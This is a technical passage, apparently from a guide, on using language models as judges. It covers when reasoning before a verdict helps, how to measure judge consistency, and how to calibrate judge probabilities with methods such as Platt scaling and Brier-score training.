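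This still doesn't show that the stated reason determined the verdict, because a judge could update its explanation while deciding on other grounds. Checking whether the verdict also changes gives stronger evidence. In the presentation example, a developer could turn answer A's bullet points into ordinary sentences without changing the advice. If the judge then switches to answer B, the format decided the verdict, even if the judge gave a different reason. If it still prefers A, the developer can remove the sympathy and try again. A person should check each edited answer, because a change meant to affect only the format may also make the advice harder to follow.

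## Deciding whether the judge should reason before its verdict

Making a judge write out its own solution first can stop it from accepting most wrong maths answers. But many tasks that people give judges have no solution to write out. On those tasks, reasoning sometimes makes the judge agree less with human raters, and it always takes more compute.

The word "reasoning" has two meanings in this research, and results for one don't always hold for the other. A developer can ask any language model to write a few sentences of explanation before its verdict, or use a model trained to reason at length, usually on maths and code problems with checkable answers. The trained model's reasoning may add a thousand tokens.

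### Where reasoning makes the verdict more accurate

The cleanest experiment switches reasoning on and off in the same model, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They tested three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning raised accuracy most in maths and coding, where it also gave the most extra accuracy per extra token. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

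The researchers also read individual cases to see why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. It made no difference when the better answer was obvious. It made verdicts worse when the judge broadened its evaluation and gave weight to things irrelevant to the question.

The maths and code labels in these benchmarks mostly record which answer is correct, so the gains show that reasoning makes a judge better at checking answers, which is different from matching people's preferences.

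### Consistency with and without an explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the Easy set, the answers come from models of very different ability. In the Hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so judging them resembles choosing among answers in best-of-n.

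SAGE measures two kinds of inconsistency. Intra-pair instability is the flip rate, also counting changes to or from a tie. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for them to form a ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, two verdicts must change, because reversing one preference means changing its verdict in each order.

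In the main experiment, 13 judges explained themselves before each verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated it with an instruction to give the verdict alone. Instability for five of the judges was as follows (lower is better):

| Judge | Easy, with → without explanation | Hard, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 → 0.082 | 0.250 → 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 → 0.129 | 0.467 → 0.349 |
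| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 → 0.152 | 0.502 → 0.417 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 → 0.180 | 0.413 → 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 → 0.364 | 0.573 → 0.625 |

Removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the Easy set, but only 7 on the Hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that on hard comparisons weaker models depend on the explanation, while some of the best do well without it. This pattern holds only loosely, since GPT-4o-mini, which was among the least consistent judges, improved by 17% without an explanation, while the much stronger GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Some judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, may also have reasoned internally in both conditions, since the instruction removed only the written explanation.

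Surprisingly, without an explanation, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on Easy maths questions, but 9 of the 13 became more consistent on Hard ones. The consistency measures may be responsible, because a judge that called every pair a tie or always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score of zero on both. When six solutions come from one capable model, several are probably equally correct, and a judge that quickly answers "tie" in both orders counts as consistent.

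Among the 13 judges, those that were less consistent on SAGE also made more errors on labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.80 for LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. But this doesn't establish that making a particular judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Consistency also doesn't imply agreement with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judge models and three people rate analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness was unavoidable because the three people barely agreed, which made their average noisy.

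Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, whose instability was 0.145 on the Easy set and 0.332 on the Hard set. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between people. The judges' figures look similar but measure only how inconsistent each judge was across the two orders.

The same study tested a kind of reasoning that needs less compute, in which the judge wrote a rubric once per question and applied it to every pair of answers. This reduced instability by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%, so some of the inconsistency evidently arose because the judge changed its criteria from one pair to the next. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high also helped slightly.

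### Netflix's four subjective tasks

The best evidence against having judges reason by default comes from labels people gave under a company's own guidelines. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested judges on four yes-or-no questions from Netflix's recommendation system: whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines, whether a generated response complies with them, whether the response's text answers the query, and whether the recommended title does.

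The paper reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The F1 score for "yes" combines precision (the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" items it finds). The proprietary models, which the paper doesn't name, were a general-purpose model and a reasoning model.

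| Task | General model, direct | General model, reasons first | Reasoning model, low / high effort | Mistral-7B, direct → reasons first | Qwen2.5-7B, direct → reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.895 / 0.874 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.564 / 0.580 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Response sensitivity, eight votes | 0.690 | 0.574 | 0.615 / 0.623 | not reported | not reported |
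| Quality of text | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.882 / 0.863 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Quality of title | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.503 / 0.502 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Most of the general model's losses are small. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01, so a gap as small as 0.622 versus 0.619 could be due to chance. Voting had a much larger effect. Taking the majority of eight runs raised the direct judge's score on response sensitivity from 0.622 to 0.690, but lowered the score with reasoning from 0.619 to 0.574. Voting cancels mistakes that vary from run to run and reinforces those that recur, so the reasoning runs probably repeated the same mistakes.

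Reasoning mostly helped the smaller open models. Mistral-7B improved on all four tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on two. Dong and colleagues suggest that models with strong mathematical training apply rigid, proof-like logic to questions of taste and sensitivity, while Mistral, which is weaker at maths, reasons more flexibly. Another possible explanation is that weaker judges have more room to improve, and two models are too few to tell which is right.

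Training the judge on verdicts alone did not fix its reasoning. On query sensitivity, Qwen's explanations shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, and its score dropped from 0.805 to 0.749. Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse, in which guessing the label earns as much reward as reasoning about it, so training favours guessing. Rewarding length lowered the score further, to 0.210, because the model filled its entire 8,192-token limit with repetitive nonsense.

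A third reward gave a bonus for length only when the verdict was correct, and only up to 1,000 tokens. It raised Qwen's score to 0.851 on query sensitivity and to 0.572 on the quality of titles, where reasoning had not helped before. Reasoning can therefore help on subjective tasks after suitable training. But it may not be the best use of the labels, because the published comparison doesn't include a version of Qwen trained on the same labels to answer directly.

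Dong and colleagues also had the general model reason as each of 1,500 fictional people. On one sensitivity task, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. The researchers conclude that much apparent error comes from an unsuitable style of reasoning. But a persona also changes the judge's standards, and a strict moderator would give different verdicts from a lenient one even if neither wrote out any reasoning. The 0.792 is also the best of 1,500 attempts on the same items, so that persona would probably score lower on new ones. A developer who wants to use a persona should choose it using one set of labels and test it on another.

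### How one line of reasoning hides a split

Reasoning can also remove information about how close a decision was. Take the user whose presentation went badly, and suppose a judge writes a rationale about empathy in 60% of runs and one about practical detail in the other 40%. After the first rationale, it gives answer A a probability of 0.99. After the second, it gives A only 0.01. Across all runs, the probability of a verdict for A is:

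0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

The judge is split about 60/40, but no single run shows this. Each run reports near certainty, because the verdict follows from whichever rationale came before it. If the developer always takes the model's most likely next word, the judge may write the empathy rationale every time, and repeating the run won't reveal the split either. Averaging over many randomly sampled runs would recover it, at the price of generating many rationales. (Whether 60% of people would also prefer A is a question of calibration.)

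Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a judge's score distribution narrows when it explains its reasoning first. They asked four judge models for scores from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each possible score, with and without a brief explanation beforehand. After rescaling to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

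The spread is useful because it allows finer scores. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The mean scores are 7.4 and 7.1, so A wins. Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of their 120 cases. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

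Removing the explanation helps more when the judge's score is the mean of its score distribution than when it is the most likely score. For answers scored one at a time on RewardBench, removing it raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. A developer who compares a reasoning judge with a direct judge's most likely score will therefore underestimate how accurate the direct judge can be.

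The MT-Bench results are the most relevant to agreement with people, since the labels are human votes. Wang and colleagues kept the 1,132 comparisons on which the voters were unanimous. With the mean, accuracy was:

| Judge | Scores each answer separately, with → without explanation | Chooses between two answers, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% → 83.2% | 87.3% → 85.9% |
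| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% → 81.5% | 80.0% → 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% → 74.0% | 73.5% → 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 72.1% → 81.6% | 75.4% → 33.4% |

Explaining before the verdict hurts the three small judges when they score answers separately but helps when they choose between two. Without an explanation, Prometheus-2-7B falls well below chance at choosing. Comparing two long texts in a single step seems too hard for these models, and asking them to score both answers in one prompt largely removes the need for an explanation. Explaining first makes little difference to GPT-4o with either form of verdict.

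These models dated from 2024 or earlier and wrote only brief explanations. That may be why GPT-4o did not benefit from reasoning even on RewardBench's reasoning questions, whereas *Reasoning Is Not Free* reports large gains in maths and coding. Using unanimous comparisons also excludes contested ones, where losing the spread should matter most.

### Giving the verdict before the critique

Language models write from left to right, so a judge's critique can explain the verdict without influencing it if the critique comes second. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric.

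The researchers used these verdicts as rewards to train two small language models, and a stronger model then graded the results on four test sets. Giving the verdict first produced the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, including two ties. It was best in all eight settings with the 3-billion-parameter judge but in only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. An inaccurate critique may bias a weak judge towards the wrong verdict. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, so it may have thought about the answer before writing the verdict or the critique. Many of the score differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

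The verdicts showed a similar but weaker pattern. Verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Compared with critique-first, it accepted more answers that met a criterion but also more that did not, so part of the change was greater leniency. With verdict-first, the critique supported the verdict more often in seven of eight settings, as expected when the judge writes the critique to fit a verdict it has already given.

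The correct labels in this experiment came from a majority vote of three stronger models, one of which also graded the trained models, so the results don't show which format human raters would agree with more. They are still a good reason for developers who need explanations to try putting the verdict first, as long as nobody treats the critique as the cause of the verdict. Developers also need to measure rationale consistency separately.

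### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Since many comparisons are easy, a developer can save most of the cost by using reasoning on the hard ones alone. In CAMEL, the judge built by Zhu and colleagues, the model first outputs "A" or "B" as a single token. The system then calculates the margin, the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two tokens:

c = |ln P(A) − ln P(B)|

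The judge keeps its first verdict if the margin is at least 5, which requires giving one token a probability of at least 0.993. Otherwise, it writes a reflection and gives a second verdict. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 has a margin of only 2.2, so it triggers a reflection.

A judge that has already given a verdict might just repeat it. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues trained CAMEL on two copies of each comparison, one with the first verdict forced to "A" and the other with it forced to "B". The reward depended only on the second verdict, so the judge had to learn to change the first verdict only if it was wrong.

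| Version of CAMEL | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflects when the margin is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Selective reflection thus achieved about 70% of the possible gain. It also beat two 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges while generating far fewer tokens. The best earlier judge in the comparison averaged 79.7%. The version that always reflects beat it by 3.2 points, which is the paper's headline figure, and the selective version beat it by 1.4.

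The second judge can also be a different model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 6,800 human comparisons to make a fast judge that compares two answers without writing any text. When this judge is uncertain, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

Their method separates two reasons for uncertainty. People may be divided about a pair, in which case more thinking can't produce a verdict they would all accept. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the judge's training data, in which case a stronger judge can help. Xu and colleagues route pairs by the second kind only, which they estimate as:

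u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair inside the model, Σ records which kinds of pair the training data covered poorly, and λ is a scaling factor. A familiar pair has a u close to 1, and u rises as the pair becomes less familiar. CAMEL's margin does not measure familiarity. If the judge gives nearly equal probabilities to a long and a short answer about necklaces because people's tastes differ, CAMEL uses extra compute on a reflection that may add nothing.

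On RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most unfamiliar pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
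| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Routing 44.1% of the pairs by u was 4.8 points more accurate than routing the same share at random. But DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs, which were harder. Random routing took 2,615 seconds. Interpolating between the rows suggests that routing by u would reach about 79% accuracy in that time, roughly 2 points more than random routing.

The benefit of the stronger judge again depended on the task. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 59.5% to 95.7% on maths and from 54.2% to 87.8% on code, but only from 67.1% to 76.8% on chat and from 91.2% to 92.0% on safety. Neither reasoning nor size can explain all of these gains. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the fast judge, but a conference poster by Xu and colleagues reports that on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, the generative judge Qwen3-8B scored 74.4%, close to DeepSeek-R1's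 78.9% and far above the 46.6% of a scalar reward model of similar size.

With a fixed budget, the developer can set a price for computation. Reasoning is worthwhile on an item if:

increase in the chance of a correct verdict > λ × extra tokens

This λ is the minimum gain in accuracy the developer requires per token, and the developer raises it until average token use fits the budget. If λ is 10 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, a 900-token rationale is worth generating only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 9 points. RACER, the router in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, learns to predict which items meet a condition like this.

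A router trained on last month's prompts may make worse choices on next month's, so RACER gives extra weight during training to items where the router's choices led to wrong verdicts or high costs. The temperature, τ, controls how much extra weight they get. With τ at 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one in the accuracy calculation, and a lower τ widens the difference. In the researchers' experiments with changed prompts, RACER achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than ordinary routing.

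### Choosing by task type

These results suggest where to start, but the developer should test the options on their own tasks, using a few hundred items of each type with ratings from several people. The developer runs the same model in four ways: a direct verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, a short explanation followed by a verdict, and, if the model supports it, full reasoning. They present each pair of answers in both orders. For the direct judge, they use the mean score or the probability of each verdict.

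When a judge is tested with and without reasoning on the same items, only the items where the two verdicts differ affect which version agrees more with raters. Suppose the verdicts differ on 60 of 400 comparisons, and the majority of raters agrees with the reasoning version on 38 and the direct version on 22. Reasoning then raises agreement by 16 items, or 4 percentage points. The standard error is about √60 / 400, or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost 8 points. A gain this uncertain may not justify hundreds of extra tokens per verdict.

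| Task | Starting point | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and rules that can be checked, such as a character limit | Reasoning, with the judge's own answer first where there is one | The judge can't solve the problems itself |
| Facts | A direct verdict, with a reference answer if one exists | Reasoning rejects more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones |
| Helpfulness, tone and style | Separate scores without an explanation, using the mean | A small judge has to choose between two answers in one step |
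| A company's own guidelines on taste or sensitivity | A direct verdict from a strong model | The judge is small, or training has improved its reasoning on these labels |
| Many drafts of one answer | One rubric per question, applied to every draft | The rubric lowers agreement with raters |
| A mixture of easy and hard items | A direct verdict, with reasoning when the judge is unsure | Most of the uncertain items are ones that divide people |

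Safety classifiers that apply a long written policy need a separate test, because the small gains from reasoning on safety benchmarks were measured by having judges compare two answers. A developer who wants to use reasoning on only some items can set the uncertainty threshold with the same labelled items. The developer starts with no reasoning and sends progressively more of the uncertain items to the reasoning judge, stopping when the next batch no longer improves agreement with the raters enough to justify the token cost.

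## Turning verdicts into calibrated probabilities

A developer cannot tell from a verdict of "A" whether 55% or 95% of raters would also choose A. Most judges can supply a number too, but it is usually too extreme. To turn it into a trustworthy probability, the developer chooses what the probability should predict, reads a first estimate from the judge, averages it over both orders of the answers, fits a correction on items that people have labelled, and tests the corrected probabilities on other labelled items.

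### Choosing what to predict

"The probability that A is better" can have several right values for the same pair of answers. Suppose each rater prefers A with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of three raters prefers A if all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

For a majority of five, the probability is 0.837, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.78 is well calibrated for panels of three but overconfident about the next user. This mistake is easy to make because many datasets contain only majority labels. Testing on more majority labels won't reveal it, since they overstate individual agreement in the same way.

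If the judge picks an answer for one user, the natural target is the share of raters who prefer A. The majority of a panel makes sense as a target when a panel of that size has the final say. Factual correctness is a third possible target. (The developer must also decide whose votes count, as with any human label.)

Some research on calibration doesn't involve human raters. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give their answers, and they call a close match between the two calibration. A model could match GPT-5.4's scores perfectly and still mispredict human ratings wherever GPT-5.4 differs from them.

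### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the judge's probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the predicted outcome happened:

ECE = Σ (n_i / N) × |observed share_i − average probability_i|

Here n_i is the number of items in bin i, and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 on 60 pairs and 0.65 on another 40. If raters agree with it 75% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

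Even a constant guess can have an ECE of zero. If raters prefer A in 60% of the test pairs and a program reports 0.6 for every pair, all the pairs fall into one bin, where the average probability and the observed share are both 0.6.

The Brier score exposes such a program. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where y is 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise:

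Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. The constant guess of 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If another judge reports 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the other half, and raters prefer A at exactly those rates, its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.15 because it distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

A judge also gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. If 70% of raters prefer A, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives a worse 0.25. No probability can do better than 0.21 on such a pair, so every judge scores worse on a dataset where raters are divided. A developer should therefore compare a judge with the constant guess on the same items, not with a judge tested on a different dataset.

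Small samples inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge's probabilities were spread evenly over ten bins, a test on 200 items would still give an ECE of about 0.07, because the observed share in each bin of 20 varies by chance. With 2,000 items, the ECE would be about 0.02.

### Reading a probability from the judge

Developers can get a first estimate in several ways. Reading the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" takes the least compute, but if the judge reasons first, these mostly reflect whichever rationale it has just written. Running the judge repeatedly and counting its verdicts avoids that problem, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 0.1. Developers can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, which works even if the provider hides the token probabilities.

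Score distributions from a judge that scores answers separately can also yield a preference probability. In the earlier example, answer A got a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while B got a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. A has the higher mean, but the difference between the means is not a probability. If the two scores are independent, A's is higher with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, B's is higher with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and they tie with probability 0.58. Splitting the ties evenly gives A a 0.65 probability of being preferred.

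*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained judges to produce a distribution over the scores 1 to 9. Replacing the mean with the most likely score lowered their results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the mean is usually more accurate.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared the other readouts on 1,000 pairs of answers with ten votes each. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the figures show how well each method predicts a simulated population. The squared error compares the judge's probability with the share of votes:

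| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen2.5-7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Share of 30 runs | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted correction | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
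| Judge trained to predict the votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Among the uncorrected methods, stated confidence after reasoning did best for both judges. Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 30 hardly helped. A simple correction to the token probabilities reduced squared error more than any change of readout did.

The best readout varies between judges, however. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier on JudgeBench. These are the ECEs for six of them:

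| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten runs | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.14 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Most of the error was overconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave a confidence above 90% or below 10% on 43% of the pairs, but it was right on only 54% of those. Running a judge repeatedly didn't reliably show which verdicts were doubtful, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

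The largest errors may partly reflect how the verdicts were scored. Mistral Nemo was right on only about 20% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In JudgeBench's standard procedure, the judge compares each pair in both orders, so verdicts that changed with the order may have been counted as wrong. If so, part of what looks like overconfidence is position bias. The labels mark which answer is correct, so these figures don't show how well the judges would predict human preferences.

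### Averaging over answer orders

Position bias distorts probabilities as well as verdicts, so the developer should get a probability for A in both orders and average the two, preferably as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5 and grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose that the log-odds for answer A would be 1 (a probability of 0.73) without position bias, and that the judge adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then gets 2.5 (0.92) when it comes first and −0.5 (0.38) when it comes second. These log-odds average to 1, so the bias cancels exactly. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.65, which favours the same answer but understates the judge's preference. In practice the bias varies from pair to pair and never cancels perfectly. The developer also has to cap extreme probabilities, for instance at 0.01 and 0.99,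 because a stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds.

If a judge has no position bias, its probability for A in one order and its probability for B in the other should add up to 1, because they describe opposite outcomes. Li and colleagues measured how far the sum was from 1. For Gemma's token probabilities, the average gap was 0.19. A fitted correction reduced it to 0.12, but the share of pairs on which the two orders gave the same verdict stayed at 79.6%. The correction had moved both probabilities towards 0.5, which brought their sum closer to 1 without making the judge less dependent on the order. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge is free of position bias, and developers should also check how often the verdict flips when the order is swapped.

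### Fitting a correction

The most common correction is Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks the log-odds and can also shift them:

corrected p = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The slope, a, is below 1 for an overconfident judge, and b is the offset. Suppose a judge says 0.95, but raters agree with it only 75% of the time. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.75 are 1.10. With no offset, the slope is 1.10 / 2.94, or about 0.37. A stated 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, which the slope reduces to 0.52, and σ(0.52) is about 0.63. The same slope gives:

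| Judge's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

Comparisons averaged over both orders need no offset. If A's corrected probability of beating B is 0.63, B's probability of beating A must be 0.37, and the formula guarantees this only when the offset b is zero. Questions about a single answer, such as whether it is correct, need an offset because "yes" and "no" aren't interchangeable.

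In practice, a program finds the values of a and b that minimize the average loss over all the labelled items, with the loss calculated as in Bradley–Terry training. If several people rated a pair, each vote can be entered separately, so the fit can use 7–3 splits as well as unanimous votes.

The method fits only one or two numbers, so it needs few labels, but the result is still uncertain. If raters agree with the judge on 75 of 100 items that it scores 0.95, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 67% to 83%. With 1,000 such items, the interval narrows to about 72% to 78%.

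*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) applied the method to human votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight judges scored pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and the researchers averaged the score differences into one number per pair. They then fitted a single slope for each judge, leaving out comparisons that people had called a tie. The slopes ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, but they are per point of score difference, so they are not comparable with the 0.37 above. An answer with a two-point lead had a 67% chance of winning the human vote when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, and a 77% chance when Qwen3.5-27B was. Without the fitted slope, the sigmoid function would have given 88% for the same lead.

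For Qwen3-32B, the best-calibrated of the eight judges, fitting the slope reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. Large score differences were informative for all the judges, but less than one might expect. When neither the judge nor the human voter called a tie, they agreed 53% of the time when the score difference was smallest and 85% of the time when it was more than four points.

To see whether the correction works on new material, the developer must test it on items left out of the fit. If several pairs share a prompt, splitting the items at random isn't enough, because the same prompts would then appear in both the fitting and test data. All pairs from one prompt should go on the same side of the split. Kargi and Salinas went further. For each of 55 language models, they fitted the slope without any human votes involving that model, and the slopes hardly changed.

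In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a Platt correction on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. Their judge, trained on users' follow-up messages in real conversations, had an expected calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.088 for an older scalar reward model. Some judges evidently remain harder to calibrate even after a correction.

The judge and the raters can also use a fixed scale differently. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts a percentile-matching method from educational testing. If 80% of the judge's scores are 8 or below and 80% of human ratings are 7 or below, an 8 from the judge becomes a 7. This avoids treating the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. But matching the two distributions doesn't ensure that the right answers get the high scores. Even a random judge's scores would match the human distribution after this adjustment,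 so the developer still has to check agreement item by item.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

A correction can fail when the judge scores answers unlike those in the labelled sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this by using a corrected judge to train a language model, whose answers changed during training. The judge, FxAI-DM, has 26 billion parameters and reads a problem and an answer, then gives a probability that the answer is correct without writing any text. The researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, so the results are a company's test of its own model. They also provide little evidence about predicting human preferences, because the labels record correct answers to maths problems.

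The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training. The slope was 1.04 and the offset was −0.56, so the correction mainly shifted the probabilities down. A raw 0.90 became 0.85, and a raw 0.50 became 0.36.

The correction carried over fairly well to 25,600 answers that the model wrote during training, with an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077. For comparison, the researchers used the ordinary token probabilities of FxAI-DM's base model, with the same averaging and its own correction. That judge had an ECE of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106.

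Better calibration did not clearly produce a better language model. Training with FxAI-DM raised accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Training with the token-probability judge reached 75.5%, but the 1.3-point difference between it and FxAI-DM was small enough to be noise. Each result comes from a single training run.

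The correction worked less well on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems the language model usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but just 17% of the answers were correct. An offset partly reflects how common correct answers were in the labelled sample, so it becomes wrong when the share of correct answers changes.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the maths correction to four other kinds of task. It reduced FxAI-DM's ECE on all four, though only from 0.16 to 0.14 on code, where answers with a raw probability above 0.9 were right just 74% of the time. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE to 0.09. The maths correction worsened the token-probability judge's calibration on all four tasks, raising its ECE from 0.20 to 0.30 on instruction following. A developer should therefore collect a small labelled sample for each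 type of task, even if one correction has worked well so far.

An ordinary scalar reward model may still be the better choice for predicting preferences. After both judges were calibrated on the same 100 labels, one such model had a Brier score of 0.079 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.160 for FxAI-DM. But its scores needed calibration because its training had fixed only the differences between them. When the researchers applied the sigmoid function directly to its scores for single answers, it gave a probability of 0.90 where only 47% of answers were correct.

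### Training the judge to predict votes

Instead of correcting a judge afterwards, a developer can train it to report the share of raters who prefer each answer. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways, each with a budget of 50,000 votes. In the first, 5,000 pairs received ten votes each, and the judge learned to write the resulting share as a number. In the second, 50,000 pairs received one vote each, and reinforcement learning gave the judge a reward based on the Brier score:

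reward = 1 − (p − y)²

The judge can learn the share this way even though it is trained on only one vote per pair. Suppose 70% of the population prefers B. Reporting 1.0 for B earns an average reward of 0.70, while reporting 0.7 earns 0.79. Over many similar pairs, the judge earns the highest average reward by reporting the true share.

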